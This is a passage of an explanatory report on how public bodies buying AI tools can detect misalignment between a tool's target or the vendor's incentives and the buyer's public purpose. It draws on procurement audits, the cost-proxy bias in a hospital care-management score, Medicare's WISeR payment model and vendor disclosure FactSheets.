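# How public-sector buyers detect and correct misalignment in third-party AI tools

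## What a public body buys when it buys an AI tool

Public procurement is how governments obtain goods and services from outside suppliers. Most of the artificial intelligence that hospitals, councils, schools, police forces and ministries use comes from such suppliers, because few of these bodies can build their own. US federal agencies disclosed more than 3,600 uses of AI for 2025, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). They gave development details for only about 1,600 of these. Contractors helped develop about 63% of that group, and 72% of those in full operation. Smaller governments probably depend on suppliers even more. Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024), and five of the cities could not develop AI themselves.

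The buyer is the public body that pays for and uses the tool, including its procurement staff, managers and front-line professionals. The vendor is the company that sells the tool, and it may rely on a model that another company developed. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Buying AI* (2024) points out that private suppliers often owe a duty to their shareholders and have weaker reasons than public bodies to weigh the benefit to society. This can lead to misalignment, a lasting divergence between the buyer's public purpose and what the tool outputs or what its makers built it to optimise.

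### What the tool produces

Many of the AI tools that public bodies buy sort cases. A scoring tool takes the record of a case and returns a score, a number that represents how likely some outcome is. Someone sets a threshold, and the tool raises an alert or flags the case for staff when the score is above it.

Suppose a council wants to find tenants who are likely to lose their homes within six months, so that housing officers can step in early. It tries a vendor's tool on 1,000 households from last year's records, where it already knows that 50 lost their homes. With the threshold at 70 out of 100, the invented results look like this:

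| | Lost their home | Kept their home | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 90 | 120 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 860 | 880 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The 90 households in the top row that kept their homes are false alarms, and the 20 below the threshold that lost theirs are missed cases. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the tool flags, here 30 out of 50, or 60%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are real, here 30 out of 120, or 25%, so three in four visits would go to households that were not going to lose their homes.

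Lowering the threshold to 50 might flag 300 households and catch 42 of the 50, which would raise sensitivity to 84% and lower positive predictive value to 14%. The better setting depends on how bad a wasted visit is compared with an unforeseen eviction, and on how many visits the officers can make in a week. The council knows far more about both than the vendor does.

Overall accuracy and positive predictive value can both mislead a buyer. Overall accuracy, the share of all cases that the tool classifies correctly, is 89% in the table, but a tool that never flagged anybody would reach 95%. Positive predictive value depends on how common the outcome is. In a borough where only 10 households in 1,000 lose their homes, the same tool, with the same sensitivity and rate of false alarms, would flag 6 real cases and about 94 false ones.

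South Wales Police used facial recognition cameras to look for people on a watchlist, and a challenge to that use reached the Court of Appeal in *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors* (2020), published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary. One officer reviewed about a year of deployments and counted 290 alerts, of which 82 were true and 208 false, a positive predictive value of 28%. He could not have calculated the system's sensitivity, because nobody knew the identity of the people who had passed the cameras without triggering an alert. Buyers of scoring tools often have this problem, because they see false alarms when they follow them up but find missed cases only if they look for them.

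A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions, summarise records and draft letters on almost any subject. A scoring tool gives one number per case, which the buyer can compare with what happened. A language model's open-ended text is harder to check because there is often no single right answer, and the developer may update or replace the model during the contract.

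With either kind, the buyer mostly acquires a right to use something that the vendor keeps running. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the US Congress's Government Accountability Office, examined 13 AI acquisitions at four federal agencies. Most of the contracts covered services, and most of the licences covered software supplied as a service. The auditors chose the 13 for variety, so the proportions may not hold across government, but they give a reason to expect the pattern, which is that AI needs continuing assessment, unlike a one-off product. Because the vendor keeps running the tool, it can also change the tool while the buyer is using it. The maker of the South Wales software told the court that it released a new version of its algorithm roughly once a year.

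A vendor's tool may use a model developed by another company. According to Wall Street Journal reports cited by Brookings, the US Defense Department used Claude, Anthropic's language model, through its contract with the data company Palantir. In such an arrangement, the buyer's contract is with the vendor, so the buyer has at best indirect influence over the developer.

### One purchase, from need to renewal

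Federal buyers in the United States divide a purchase into pre-award, award and post-award phases, and the city employees described much the same sequence in six steps. The council's tenancy tool would go through it roughly as follows.

**Need.** The service manager, who runs the housing service, sees that officers hear about evictions too late and asks for help. Housing officers are the domain professionals, meaning people trained in the work the tool supports, and they know which warnings they could act on. The procurement officer should already be involved. Open Contracting Partnership's *Your role as a procurement officer* gives that officer a part in defining the use case as well as in running the purchase. Vague requirements at this stage cause problems later. Officials on Maven, a Pentagon system that analyses imagery to find potential targets, told GAO that the department first funded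 it without well-defined requirements in order to move fast. They then could not hold vendors to weekly deliverables, and they are adding performance requirements before they award follow-on contracts.

**Tender.** The procurement officer turns the need into a solicitation, often a request for proposals, that tells vendors what the buyer wants and invites them to bid. This officer has the most say over the procedure and how evaluators score the bids. IT staff add requirements, which in the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied covered security, ease of use, set-up and compatibility with existing systems. Reviewers in those cities did not typically ask whether the tool worked, or whether the data behind it resembled the city's own. Reviewers of ordinary software assume that the programmers made the product do what it should, and the cities made the same assumption about tools that learn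 their behaviour from data.

**Award.** Evaluators score the proposals and pick a winner. In one city, ten employees scored every vendor from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project team's qualifications, then met to choose three for a live demonstration. The demonstrations matter because vendors' sales staff shaped much of what city employees believed about the tools. One team bought a chatbot service without ever discussing the risk of wrong answers with the vendor. Lawyers and procurement staff then settle the contract, including price, support and data rights, and in some cities the elected council votes on it. Cities had to sign before they could access systems behind a vendor's paywall, and several employees regretted their contract terms only after harms had surfaced.

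Judging proposals takes technical knowledge that buyers often lack. One city procurement specialist said, "I don't really know what the risks are to working with AI." Officials at all five agencies that GAO interviewed on the subject reported too little access to experts such as data scientists and software engineers. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, the team buying a tool that helps assess benefit claims struggled to write effective criteria for choosing a vendor. At the federal cybersecurity agency, a shortage of data scientists and security experts delayed acquisition work, and the team there also relies on such experts to oversee the vendor after the contract is awarded. Hiring has not closed the gap. Brookings found that just under 3% of the more than 56,000 technical jobs the federal government has advertised since 2016 explicitly mentioned AI skills.

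Besides technical experts, buying teams may lack the professionals who will use the tool. In April 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to assemble teams from acquisition, IT, privacy, civil rights, law, budgeting and several other fields. GAO's account of the list does not name these users, though it leaves room for others "as necessary". Hospitals seem to involve them more closely in evaluation. In a 2024 survey by ONC, the US government's health IT office, 60% of hospitals using predictive AI made division or department leaders accountable for evaluating it, while 41% made IT staff accountable.

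**Contract management.** Once the vendor has installed the tool and housing officers start to see its alerts, somebody has to monitor whether it works. Usually that is the IT team or the department that bought it, and sometimes procurement. City employees disagreed about whose job it was, and many thought the vendor should do it, though a vendor has little reason to report poor results. One city's gunshot detection vendor supplied neither performance evaluations nor advice on how to do them, so staff developed their own measures. Another city had trouble reaching its vendor, then discovered that its contract allowed five support calls.

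**Renewal.** When the term ends, the buyer extends the contract, goes back to the market or stops using the tool. To choose well, it needs a record of how the tool has performed. Staff at FEMA, the federal disaster agency, noticed that a model for spotting damaged buildings in aerial images had trouble telling types of dwelling apart. They told the vendor but wrote nothing down, and FEMA then kept the vendor for another 12 months. It has since retired the tool. None of the four agencies in GAO's sample systematically collected lessons from its AI purchases.

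### The other ways in

Johnson and colleagues conclude that the cities acquired most of their AI in ways that skipped some or all of these steps. They based this on interviews, mainly in larger cities, and did not count purchases.

Employees buy cheap tools with purchasing cards and through subscriptions. Cities let them spend up to a set limit at their own discretion because they assume small purchases carry small risks. But even a cheap AI tool can put residents' data at risk. In one city, an employee used a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to the company that makes it. IT staff may learn of such purchases late or never. One interviewee believed their city had never bought anything related to AI, but colleagues knew it had.

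Donated tools can escape notice. *Want Accountable AI in Government?* (Johnson, Silva and Heidari, 2025) describes how Palantir donated predictive policing software to New Orleans. Because no money changed hands, the deal did not trigger a council debate or vote. Key officials and council members did not know about the partnership, which came to public attention in 2018.

Shared framework contracts are a more orderly shortcut. A central body agrees terms and prices with a set of vendors, and other public bodies order from the list. The US General Services Administration runs one such catalogue, the Federal Supply Schedule. In Britain, the Government Commercial Agency, called the Crown Commercial Service until 1 April 2026, has its own agreements, and its *Buyer's guidance* covers AI. Cities also "piggyback" on contracts that another government has signed. Buyers use these contracts to save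 time, since leaders at Veterans Affairs told GAO that an ordinary federal contract can take two years to award, but they have less control over the terms. FEMA staff who wanted a generative AI tool to help draft disaster plans used an existing contract to meet their deadlines, and found that they could not require the vendor to test the tool after award.

A public body can also get AI as a feature of software it already has or is buying for another reason. GAO separates agency-directed buying, in which an agency looks for AI to meet a need, from vendor-driven buying, in which a company offers AI that no requirement called for. For example, the General Services Administration bought software to track the maintenance of buildings and equipment, and the vendor offered a customer support chatbot as an extra that nobody had asked for. Agencies can get newer capabilities sooner this way, but if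 the contract has no terms about AI, they run a higher risk of unexpected costs and of "model drift", a decline in reliability over time. GAO classifies a purchase by who started it, regardless of the contract used, so it counts FEMA's planning tool as agency-directed even though the order went through the Federal Supply Schedule.

AI can come as part of software bought for other purposes. In ONC's survey, 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic records system in 2024, and 80% of those got at least some of it from the company that made the records system. Among hospitals on the market-leading system, 90% used predictive AI, against 50% on all others. Some of that gap may reflect size and money, since large hospitals use more predictive AI in general. Even so, a hospital's choice of records supplier, perhaps made years earlier, seems to partly determine which predictions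 its nurses see. Office software and phones can also include AI. Some federal agencies now list their commercial AI products separately, including functions within Adobe programs and iPhones, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

Improving the request for proposals does not help with any of these tools. Three of the seven cities had therefore set up an AI review outside the formal purchasing steps. This review can also cover free and low-cost tools, but it works best where every acquisition already goes through one system, and few of the cities had such a system.

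### Who answers for the decisions

Whatever the route, the public body usually stays answerable for what it does with the tool. The clearest statement of this in British law is the *Bridges* judgment. The Equality Act 2010 requires public authorities to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. The court found that South Wales Police had never satisfied itself, directly or through independent checks, that its facial recognition software was free of unacceptable bias by race or sex. The manufacturer had refused, for commercial reasons, to release details of its training data. The judges thought this might be understandable, but held that it did not discharge the force's own "non-delegable" duty. They also held that having an officer review each match before anyone acted on it was not enough, partly because people also make mistakes in identifying faces.

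The court did not find that the software was biased. The duty governs how an authority makes its decision, so it requires reasonable enquiries but does not dictate the outcome. Other countries base the responsibility on other legal grounds.

City negotiators ask vendors for indemnities, which can shift some of the cost to the vendor if, for example, a resident sues over bias. Even with an indemnity, the council with the tenancy tool would have to explain why its officers visited one household and not another.

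## What counts as misalignment in a bought tool

To judge whether a tool is misaligned, a buyer first has to say what it bought the tool to do. The council in the earlier example wanted its housing officers to reach tenants before they lost their homes. Misalignment is a lasting divergence from such a purpose, and it can take two forms.

A tool's outputs can be misaligned even when the vendor picked the right outcome to predict. For example, the tenancy tool might score tenants who speak little English too low, year after year, because the council records few of their calls. The scores would then steer officers away from people the council meant to help.

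Misalignment can also lie in the target, the quantity that a tool predicts or maximises. If the vendor had plenty of data on rent arrears and little on evictions, it might build a tool that predicts large debts. That tool would miss some tenants who lose their homes over small debts and flag some who keep theirs despite large ones. The vendor's incentives can also conflict with the buyer's aims. A council that paid per flagged household would give the vendor a reason to set the threshold low, whatever the software predicted.

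Buyers can detect bad outputs by comparing scores with what happened to people, but to find a bad target or incentive they have to learn how the vendor built the tool and makes its money. A wrong target can go unnoticed for years while the outputs look fine. For example, a tool that predicts debt instead of eviction might seem accurate until the council changes its policy on arrears, because the two might track each other closely until then.

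Computer scientists use "misalignment" in a similar sense. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) call an AI misaligned whenever the reward function it uses to choose its behaviour differs from the true welfare of the people concerned. A reward function is the formula that scores how good each result is. The buyer's definition replaces "true welfare" with the purpose of the purchase, because a council can look up the purpose it decided on but not everyone's welfare. It also covers the tool's outputs, since a buyer sees those and often has no access to the reward function.

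### What misalignment is not

Staff who distrust a tool may have one of several other problems in mind, and each needs a different remedy.

| Problem | In the tenancy tool | What would put it right |
|---|---|---|
| Bug | An update reads arrears in pence as pounds, and the tool flags half the borough | The vendor corrects the code |
| Declining accuracy | A new benefit rule changes who falls behind, and scores learned from older records get worse | The vendor retrains the tool on recent records |
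| Misuse by staff | Managers use the list to choose which tenants to take to court | The council changes what its staff do |
| Disagreement with the policy | Officers would rather help families first, and the council has decided otherwise | The council changes its policy |
| Misalignment | The tool predicts large debts instead of lost homes | The vendor changes the target, or the council changes what it pays for |

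One test for misalignment is whether the problem would remain if everything worked as its makers intended, as a wrong target would but bugs and declining accuracy would not. A bug can still become misalignment if it causes a lasting divergence between the tool's outputs and its purpose. If the vendor knows about the pence error and leaves it in place for a year, the council has a case of misalignment whatever the original cause. Misuse can also become misalignment, for instance if the vendor ships the tool with a button that refers flagged tenants straight to the legal team.

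Disagreement with a policy is the hardest thing to distinguish from misalignment, because people who oppose a policy often describe the tool that applies it as misaligned. A tool that faithfully applies a harsh benefit rule is doing what the buyer bought it for, so the complaint should be directed at the rule. Who may decide what the public interest requires is a separate question. To tell policy disagreement from misalignment, a buyer needs evidence of its purpose that does not come from the tool or the vendor. The best evidence is the law under which the buyer acts, followed by the decision that authorised the purchase and the service's own statement of need.

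### A score that predicted cost

Almost every scoring tool predicts a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the buyer cares about. The council cares about people losing their homes, but its records hold eviction orders. Tenants who leave before the hearing do not appear in those records, so a tool trained on them will not learn to find such tenants. A proxy does little harm if it tracks the real outcome in the same way for everyone. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* calls the harmful case, in which a biased proxy replaces the ideal target, "label bias".

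The best-known example comes from American hospitals, many of which use commercial scores to decide who gets a place in care-management programmes. These programmes give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one such score at a large academic hospital, comparing 6,079 primary care patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as White. The software used insurance claims, but not race, to predict the cost of each patient's care. Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified for the programme automatically. The hospital referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who could consider them for it.

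The researchers also had medical records, so they could compare the health of patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic entry, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also showed more signs of uncontrolled illness, such as high blood pressure.

The software predicted cost accurately for both Black and White patients. But American health care spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, because Black patients have less access to care. In this hospital the difference was about $1,800 per patient per year. If a health system spends $80 on one group for every $100 it spends on equally ill members of another, a patient from the first group is a quarter sicker than a patient from the second with the same costs.

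Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a programme without the disparity by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. The Black share of patients who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers tested the effect of changing the target separately, although people often quote that jump as the effect. They trained new scores on the hospital's data, one to predict total cost and another to predict the number of active chronic conditions. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% under the cost score and 26.7% under the illness score. The better target nearly doubled their share, but it was still well below the simulated figure, which relied on patients' actual illnesses, and those can't be known in advance.

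When the researchers took their results to the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on its own national data, which covered about 3.7 million insured patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This experiment on the manufacturer's data shows that it could remove most of the divergence without new data or a more sophisticated model, but not how many hospitals later received a corrected tool. According to SCAN Health Plan's slides on the study, *Dissecting algorithmic bias*, this software alone is used for 70 million patients a year, and the whole market covers 150 to 200 million.

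Predicting cost made some sense because sick people cost more, claims data are plentiful, and care-management programmes exist partly to save money. A hospital that wanted only to avoid future spending could defend the target. But hospitals bought the score to find people with complex health needs, and for that purpose it was misaligned. The score predicted cost accurately, so checking the vendor's accuracy figures would not have revealed the problem, and somebody had to ask whether cost was the right thing to predict.

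### A vendor paid from averted spending

With the care-management score, the divergence lay in what the software predicted, but in a current American programme the worry is about what the vendors earn. Medicare is the US public insurance scheme for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities. On 1 January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs it, began a six-year trial called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR). In each of six states, one technology company reviews requests for certain services, including steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators and, in some areas, skin substitutes for wounds. Doctors can ask the company for approval in advance (prior authorisation). If they don't, the same company reviews the claim before Medicare pays it. The companies use AI and other software to help with the reviews.

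CMS's *WISeR Model Participant Guide* gives the payment rule. A company earns money for each request that it refuses and that stays refused:

payment = benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The benchmark is Medicare's recent average payment for that service in that state. The discount removes savings that Medicare's ordinary contractors would have made anyway, and equals the share of such claims they refused as medically unnecessary in 2025. The quality multiplier is 100% for companies that score at least 85 out of 100 on CMS's quality measures, 95% for those between 60 and 84, and 90% for the rest. For a hypothetical service with a benchmark of $4,000 and a discount of 3%, the company earns $970 for a refusal that stands, or $873 if its quality score is below 60, and nothing for an approval.

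CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025) gives the government's reasons for the trial. Medicare pays doctors for each service, which encourages them to provide more. By one estimate, about a quarter of US health spending is waste, and Medicare's advisory commission put Medicare's spending on low-value services at between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion in 2022. Unnecessary procedures can also injure patients. CMS had evidence that prior authorisation works. After it introduced the requirement for a few outpatient procedures, its half-yearly spending on them fell by almost a third, from $51 million in late 2019 to $35 million four years later. An evaluation of a similar scheme for routine ambulance trips found no harm to quality of care or access. Paragon Health Institute, a think tank that supports the trial, calls it a targeted demonstration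 that addresses a real problem.

WISeR differs from CMS's usual arrangement by paying companies a share of the savings. According to GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), CMS pays its ordinary contractors for pre-payment reviews based on what the reviews cost them. These contractors gain nothing by refusing a claim and little by looking hard for waste. Paying a company from savings gives it a strong reason to look for waste, but also to refuse requests that deserve approval.

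CMS anticipated this, and its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists the safeguards. A licensed clinician must confirm every refusal. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, and can ask to discuss a resubmission with a clinician. The company bears the cost of those extra reviews and gets at most one payment per patient for a given service. CMS audits decisions against Medicare's existing coverage criteria, which the companies may not change. If an appeal succeeds, CMS withholds the payment or takes it back. For poor work, CMS can impose a corrective plan, withhold payments or remove a company.

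These measures remove much of the profit from a wrong refusal that somebody contests, but do much less when nobody contests it. An appeal requires the doctor to provide the service anyway, bill for it and have the claim refused. A patient who gives up after the first refusal therefore cannot appeal, and the company keeps its $970. It also keeps the money if the doctor resubmits the request with better paperwork after 120 days, because CMS then counts the request as new.

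The quality multiplier is a weak deterrent by itself. A company with 1,000 standing refusals at $970 each would lose $97,000 by falling from the top band to the bottom one, but it could recover that amount with 112 more refusals at the lower rate. Deterrence therefore has to come mostly from audits, corrective plans and the threat of removal, which depend on CMS noticing a problem.

Critics focus on the incentive to refuse care. The Lown Institute's *Overuse costs Medicare billions. Will WISeR be the fix we need?* warns that the payment rule encourages companies to refuse more, even though the institute campaigns against unnecessary care. The law firm Morgan Lewis's *CMS Is Getting WISeR About Medicare Waste* (2025) compares the rule to an earlier Medicare arrangement that let audit contractors keep a share of the improper payments they found. Other critics doubt the savings. KFF's *Examining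 the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* reports that skin substitutes account for most of the spending on WISeR services and most of its growth, and that this growth comes largely from rising prices, which prior authorisation does not directly affect.

The first results came out in autumn 2026, in a research letter by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett that HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) summarises. They compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. In the first six months, steroid injections in the spine fell by 15.0% relative to baseline, and the other listed services by 19.5%. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that volumes of services outside the programme did not change significantly. This makes it more likely that the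 reviews caused the fall. Neprash said they could not yet answer the key question of "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary".

*AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes letters, released by CMS after a lawsuit, in which the agency challenged four of the six companies in the first three months. The New Jersey company had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, when the limit for an initial decision was three days. The Ohio company had no working portal a month after its planned opening. CMS also questioned "denial patterns" at the Washington company. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, procedures that used to take about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to be approved.

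Most of these failures are not misalignment. A company earns nothing from a late letter or a broken portal, and two of the four told CMS that the worst was behind them. The questions about refusals in Washington do concern misalignment, but the letters do not establish that any patient lost necessary care. A low approval rate does not establish that either. HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter hostile to the scheme, reported in *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* that Texas officials estimated the company there approved about 62% of requests at the first attempt. Some of the other 38% may have lacked a document, and some may have been the waste that CMS was looking for.

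On the evidence so far, WISeR has a misaligned incentive, but nobody knows whether its outputs are misaligned. The law behind the trial lets the government test ways of cutting spending "while preserving or enhancing the quality of care". CMS pays the companies a quarter of the savings and reduces that payment by at most a tenth if they fall short on quality measures. The trial continues for now. The Senate declined in July to take up a repeal, but the stopgap law that funds the programme expires on 11 December 2026.

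### Why better drafting does not remove the problem

Although CMS wrote a long rulebook, a wrong refusal that nobody contests is still profitable. Economists and lawyers who study contracts would expect some gap like this no matter how carefully a buyer drafts the terms. Their argument has five steps.

Nobody can write down everything a public body wants. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list the reasons. People cannot foresee every situation, covering the ones they can foresee takes time and money, and some things that matter cannot be proved in court. The council can specify how quickly its tool must return a score, but it would struggle to write a requirement that visits leave tenants willing to answer the door next time.

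The people who design the software face the same limits when they choose its target, which is why Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call the misspecification of rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". They also describe a difference between people and software that matters to buyers. Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box carried across a room, and one day a vase stands in the way. The worker walks round it, because law, reputation and conscience supply the term that the contract left out. A robot whose reward counts only boxes will knock the vase over. In the same way, a vendor's employees can fill some gaps in a contract out of ordinary decency, but its software will handle a gap properly only if somebody notices it and changes the target.

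Economists call the power to decide whatever a contract leaves open "residual control", and it usually belongs to whoever owns the asset. A public body that pays for access to a tool on the vendor's servers does not own the tool. Unless the contract reserves a decision for the buyer, the vendor will choose the training data, the date of the next update and often the default threshold.

The fourth step is how the vendor will use that power. *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), by Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, models a government that can run a service itself or hire a contractor. The contractor can cut costs in ways that damage aspects of quality the contract cannot specify. Because it keeps the savings and does not bear the damage, it cuts too far. The paper's main example is private prisons, where hiring fewer or cheaper guards saves money and may lead to more violence.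 A software company might similarly reuse a target it already has data for, or skip a check on patients who are expensive to follow up.

Many of the decisions left to the vendor are policy decisions. Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger argue in *Procurement as Policy* (2019) that when agencies buy machine-learning systems as if they were ordinary supplies, the companies that design the systems end up choosing the targets, the thresholds and the balance between kinds of error. An agency that made these choices itself would often have to give reasons and hear from the public, but buying the system can bypass both requirements.

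If all five steps hold, a buyer should expect some divergence even from an honest vendor with a well-drafted contract, and plan to make decisions after signing. The argument does not show that the divergence will be large. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny found that contracting out works well where cutting costs does little damage to quality, or where new ideas matter more than savings. A tool that transcribes council meetings is probably such a case, since staff can compare the text with the recording. The fourth step is also weaker for a vendor that depends on its reputation with other public buyers, if those buyers hear about its failures. An incomplete contract can also be a sensible choice, since, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out, the parties may leave terms open on purpose and settle them when they know more. When they do, the buyer's bargaining position will depend on what the first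 contract gave it.

One reply is that buyers should pay for results instead of trying to specify the tool. If a vendor earns money only when patients get better, it has its own reason to handle every situation well, so the buyer need not foresee them all. CMS is also trying this with its ACCESS model, which pays digital health companies according to patients' outcomes rather than the services they deliver (Landi, *CMS extends ACCESS model to more chronic conditions*, 2026). The agency's plan for AI in medicine, published in November, anticipates more payment of this kind, according to *CMS Releases Expansive Clinical Super Intelligence Roadmap* (National Law Review, 2026).

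The reply is convincing when the result is close to the purpose, easy to verify and clearly the vendor's doing, as a blood pressure reading nearly is. In other cases, a buyer that pays for outcomes has the difficulty of choosing the right one. In WISeR, CMS chose to pay for averted spending, though it would rather pay only for the refusal of unnecessary care. To do that, it would need to know which refused patients needed the treatment, which Neprash and Barnett could not determine. CMS judged it infeasible to measure quality for each service, partly because some services have no validated measures. Cities that buy gunshot detection face a similar difficulty when they have to define an accurate alert in the contract.

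Paying heavily for one measurable result can also make the unmeasured ones worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give two examples from the economics of incentives. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores spend more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving, and mechanics who earn a bonus for each completed repair have a reason to recommend unnecessary repairs. In such cases, economists advise weakening the incentive, for instance by paying a fixed salary. Medicare's older arrangement, which covers the cost of each review, follows the same logic. It misses some waste that a reviewer with a stronger incentive would find, but it doesn't give reviewers a reason to refuse good claims.

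### Three hard cases

A tool can accurately predict the wrong target. The care-management score is the standard example, and it is clearly misaligned under the definition. This is hard for a buyer to notice because the vendor's evidence will look excellent. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a later study of the same problem, compared total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions as possible targets, using records from 1,024 patients. A buyer whose records include more than one candidate outcome may be able to make the same comparison without millions of cases.

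An inaccurate tool can still have the right target. If the tenancy tool flags 120 households and 90 of them were never going to lose their homes, it predicts the right thing badly. When the errors are more or less random, the tool is poor value and the council may want its money back, but the tool's target still matches the council's purpose. When the errors consistently go in one direction, as they did for the tenants who spoke little English, the outputs are misaligned even though the target is sound. To tell a weak tool from a misaligned one, the council has to check whom the errors harm, because the overall error rate doesn't include that information.

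The third case is a tool that does exactly what a badly conceived tender asked for. Suppose the council had asked for software that reduces the number of eviction hearings. The vendor builds a tool that finds tenants with small debts, whom one phone call can help, and hearings fall by a fifth. Families with large debts still lose their homes. The vendor has met every term of the contract, but the tool is still misaligned because the council's purpose was to prevent homelessness, and the tender described that purpose badly. Since the fault is the council's, it cannot claim a breach and will probably have to pay for the change.

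This verdict depends on finding the purpose somewhere other than the tender. If the council's own decision recorded fewer hearings as the aim, because it wanted to save court time, then the tool serves its purpose and the critics' objection is to the policy. WISeR can be judged the same way. Vendors that refused every doubtful request would be following CMS's own payment rule, so CMS could hardly accuse them of misreading it. The result would still be misaligned because of the statute's requirement to preserve or enhance quality.

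## What vendors' documents tell a buyer

Before signing a contract, a buyer knows a tool mainly through the vendor's proposals, brochures and other documents. Many American governments now also ask vendors to complete a standard disclosure form. One of the most widely adopted is the AI FactSheet of the GovAI Coalition, a group of state and local governments that began in San José in 2023. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 300 public bodies use the FactSheet.

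For the council's tenancy tool, the questions and what the answers might reveal look like this:

| Topic | What the council could ask | What an answer could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | What is the tool for, and which settings can we change? | The vendor built it to collect debts and is reselling it to prevent homelessness |
| Training data | Whose records did you use, and which field counted as "lost their home"? | The proxy, and the tenants missing from the records |
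| Test results | Which measure, what number, on whose cases? | A test against the wrong outcome, or errors that mostly harm one group |
| Known limits | For whom does it work badly? | Tenants whom the scores would steer officers away from |
| Governance | Who decides on updates and thresholds, and what do you earn money for? | A misaligned incentive, or choices the vendor has kept for itself |

A vendor's answer about training data usually reveals the most about what a tool predicts, because a model learns to predict whatever outcome the vendor's records contain. A tool trained on rent accounts predicts debt, even if the brochure describes it differently. A statement of intended use is much weaker evidence. The maker of the care-management score could have truthfully written that hospitals use it to find patients with complex needs, and readers would not have learned that it predicted cost.

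Buyers therefore have good reason to ask vendors directly what quantity the software predicts or maximises. Some prompts in the GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* come close to this, requiring vendors to explain the system's function and purpose and list its default settings. Sacramento County's *AI FactSheet*, a copy of the same form, has prompts on inputs, outputs and whether the user can stay on the current model after an update. But a vendor can give "a risk score from 0 to 100" as the output without saying what risk the score measures.

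Spotting an evasive answer takes technical knowledge. For *AI Procurement Checklists* (Zick, Kortz and colleagues, 2024), a Harvard data science lab looked for ways a vendor could comply with the World Economic Forum's procurement guidelines while defeating their purpose. Most of the tricks relied on reading a requirement narrowly. For example, the vendor of a tool that prioritises people for vaccines could supply the age, gender, race and insurance status of the patients in its training data. A procurement officer could confirm that the local population was similar, without knowing to ask how many of those patients had weak immune systems or worked on the front line. The lab was brainstorming, so its results show which evasions are possible but not how common they are.

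### What 39 completed FactSheets contained

Kuehnert and colleagues studied how vendors fill in the FactSheet, which has 23 open-ended prompts. They collected 39 sheets that vendors had submitted by October 2025, some public and some with restricted access. They also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies, for about 20 hours in total.

Two of the researchers scored the sheets separately, then settled their disagreements. They used a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights group. A score of 1 means little or no relevant information, 2 means general information without specifics, and 3 means specific information.

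Vendors did best on intended use, where 16 of the 39 sheets earned the top score. On training data, 22 sheets got the lowest score and 10 got the middle one. One vendor wrote that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods", and another that it had used "tens of thousands of images". Even the vendors in the middle group rarely explained whom their data represented. The maker of a permit-review tool, for instance, mentioned past project files from municipal departments but did not name the municipalities. Most sheets also got the lowest score on governance, where some vendors left boxes blank or gave broken links.

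Reporting on performance was no better. Twenty-one sheets contained no results, and in 18 of those the vendor named a measure but gave no number. Clearer wording would probably not have been enough, since the prompt already asks for the "current level of performance". San José's own *Vendor FactSheet for Algorithmic Systems* goes further by suggesting false positive and false negative rates as examples.

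No sheet earned the top score for performance. Vendors who gave figures typically described their test data only as internal or proprietary, as in "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". Such a percentage means little without the test cases. Others reported business results, such as a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time", which is useful to a buyer but doesn't show whether the reports are accurate.

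Vendors were therefore most open about the topic that reveals least about misalignment. The council would learn from a typical sheet what the vendor wants to sell it, but not whether the software predicts evictions or debts.

The scores measure disclosure, so a low score does not mean the tool is bad. The vendors had also chosen to join a coalition that promotes disclosure, and companies outside it may well disclose less.

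### Why vendors hold back

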